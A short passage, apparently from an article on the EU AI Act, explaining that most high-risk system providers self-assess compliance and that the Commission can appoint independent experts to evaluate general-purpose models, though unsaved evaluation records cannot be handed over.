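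Under the Act, providers of most kinds of high-risk system will assess their own compliance rather than use outside auditors. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. Those experts could ask for the judge's replies and the earlier model's results, but a developer could not provide them if it had not saved them.
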